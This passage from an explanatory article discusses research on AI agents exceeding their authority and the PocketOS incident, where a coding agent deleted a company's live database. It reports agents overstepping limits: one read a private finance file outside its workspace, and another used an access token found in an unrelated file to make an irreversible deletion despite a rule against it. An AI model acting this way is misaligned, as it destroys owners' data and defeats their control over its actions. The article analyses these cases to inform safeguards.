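The differences for reasoning effort and harm could easily be chance. The difference between malicious instructions and ordinary pressures is less likely to be, and it suggests that training models to resist attacks doesn't teach them to notice the limits of an ordinary request. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file.

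Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is too strong for everyday work, because they built every task around a known way of overstepping and put some pressure on the agent to do it. However, they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed an agent that overstepped in some other way.

Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Encouragingly, agents overstepped less often when they asked, even after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. But the researchers did not randomly assign which agents asked. Agents may have asked mainly in tasks where the limits were easier to see, and where they would have overstepped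 less often anyway. Even if asking explained the entire difference, an agent that always asked something would still exceed its authority in about one run in seven. An agent can also ask about the wrong thing, as when it asks the owner about tax and then deletes records under legal hold.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

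The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume turned out to hold the live data. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so a single command deleted both within seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also cited an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the rule was in its instructions and did not prevent the deletion. This is a reason for caution about the near-perfect results for written rules in DelegationBench, where the model only had to apply a policy to a short case.

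Here, unlike with the legal hold, a coding agent could easily have named the missing fact. It could have looked up which environments used the volume, or asked, "May I delete this volume? I haven't confirmed that the live system doesn't use it." Anyone at PocketOS would have had a reason to say no. Under both companies' guidance, the agent should also have paused because the deletion was destructive and nobody had asked for it.

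Limits on access would have worked whether or not the agent had doubts. PocketOS had created the token to manage internet domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. A token restricted to domain names would have made the command fail. Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion, or delayed it for a day or two. With backups in a separate account, PocketOS could have restored its data after the deletion.

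Crane wrote that he had not known the token could do so much. If the agent had asked only whether it could use the token, he might have said yes, thinking the token could do nothing worse than change a domain name.
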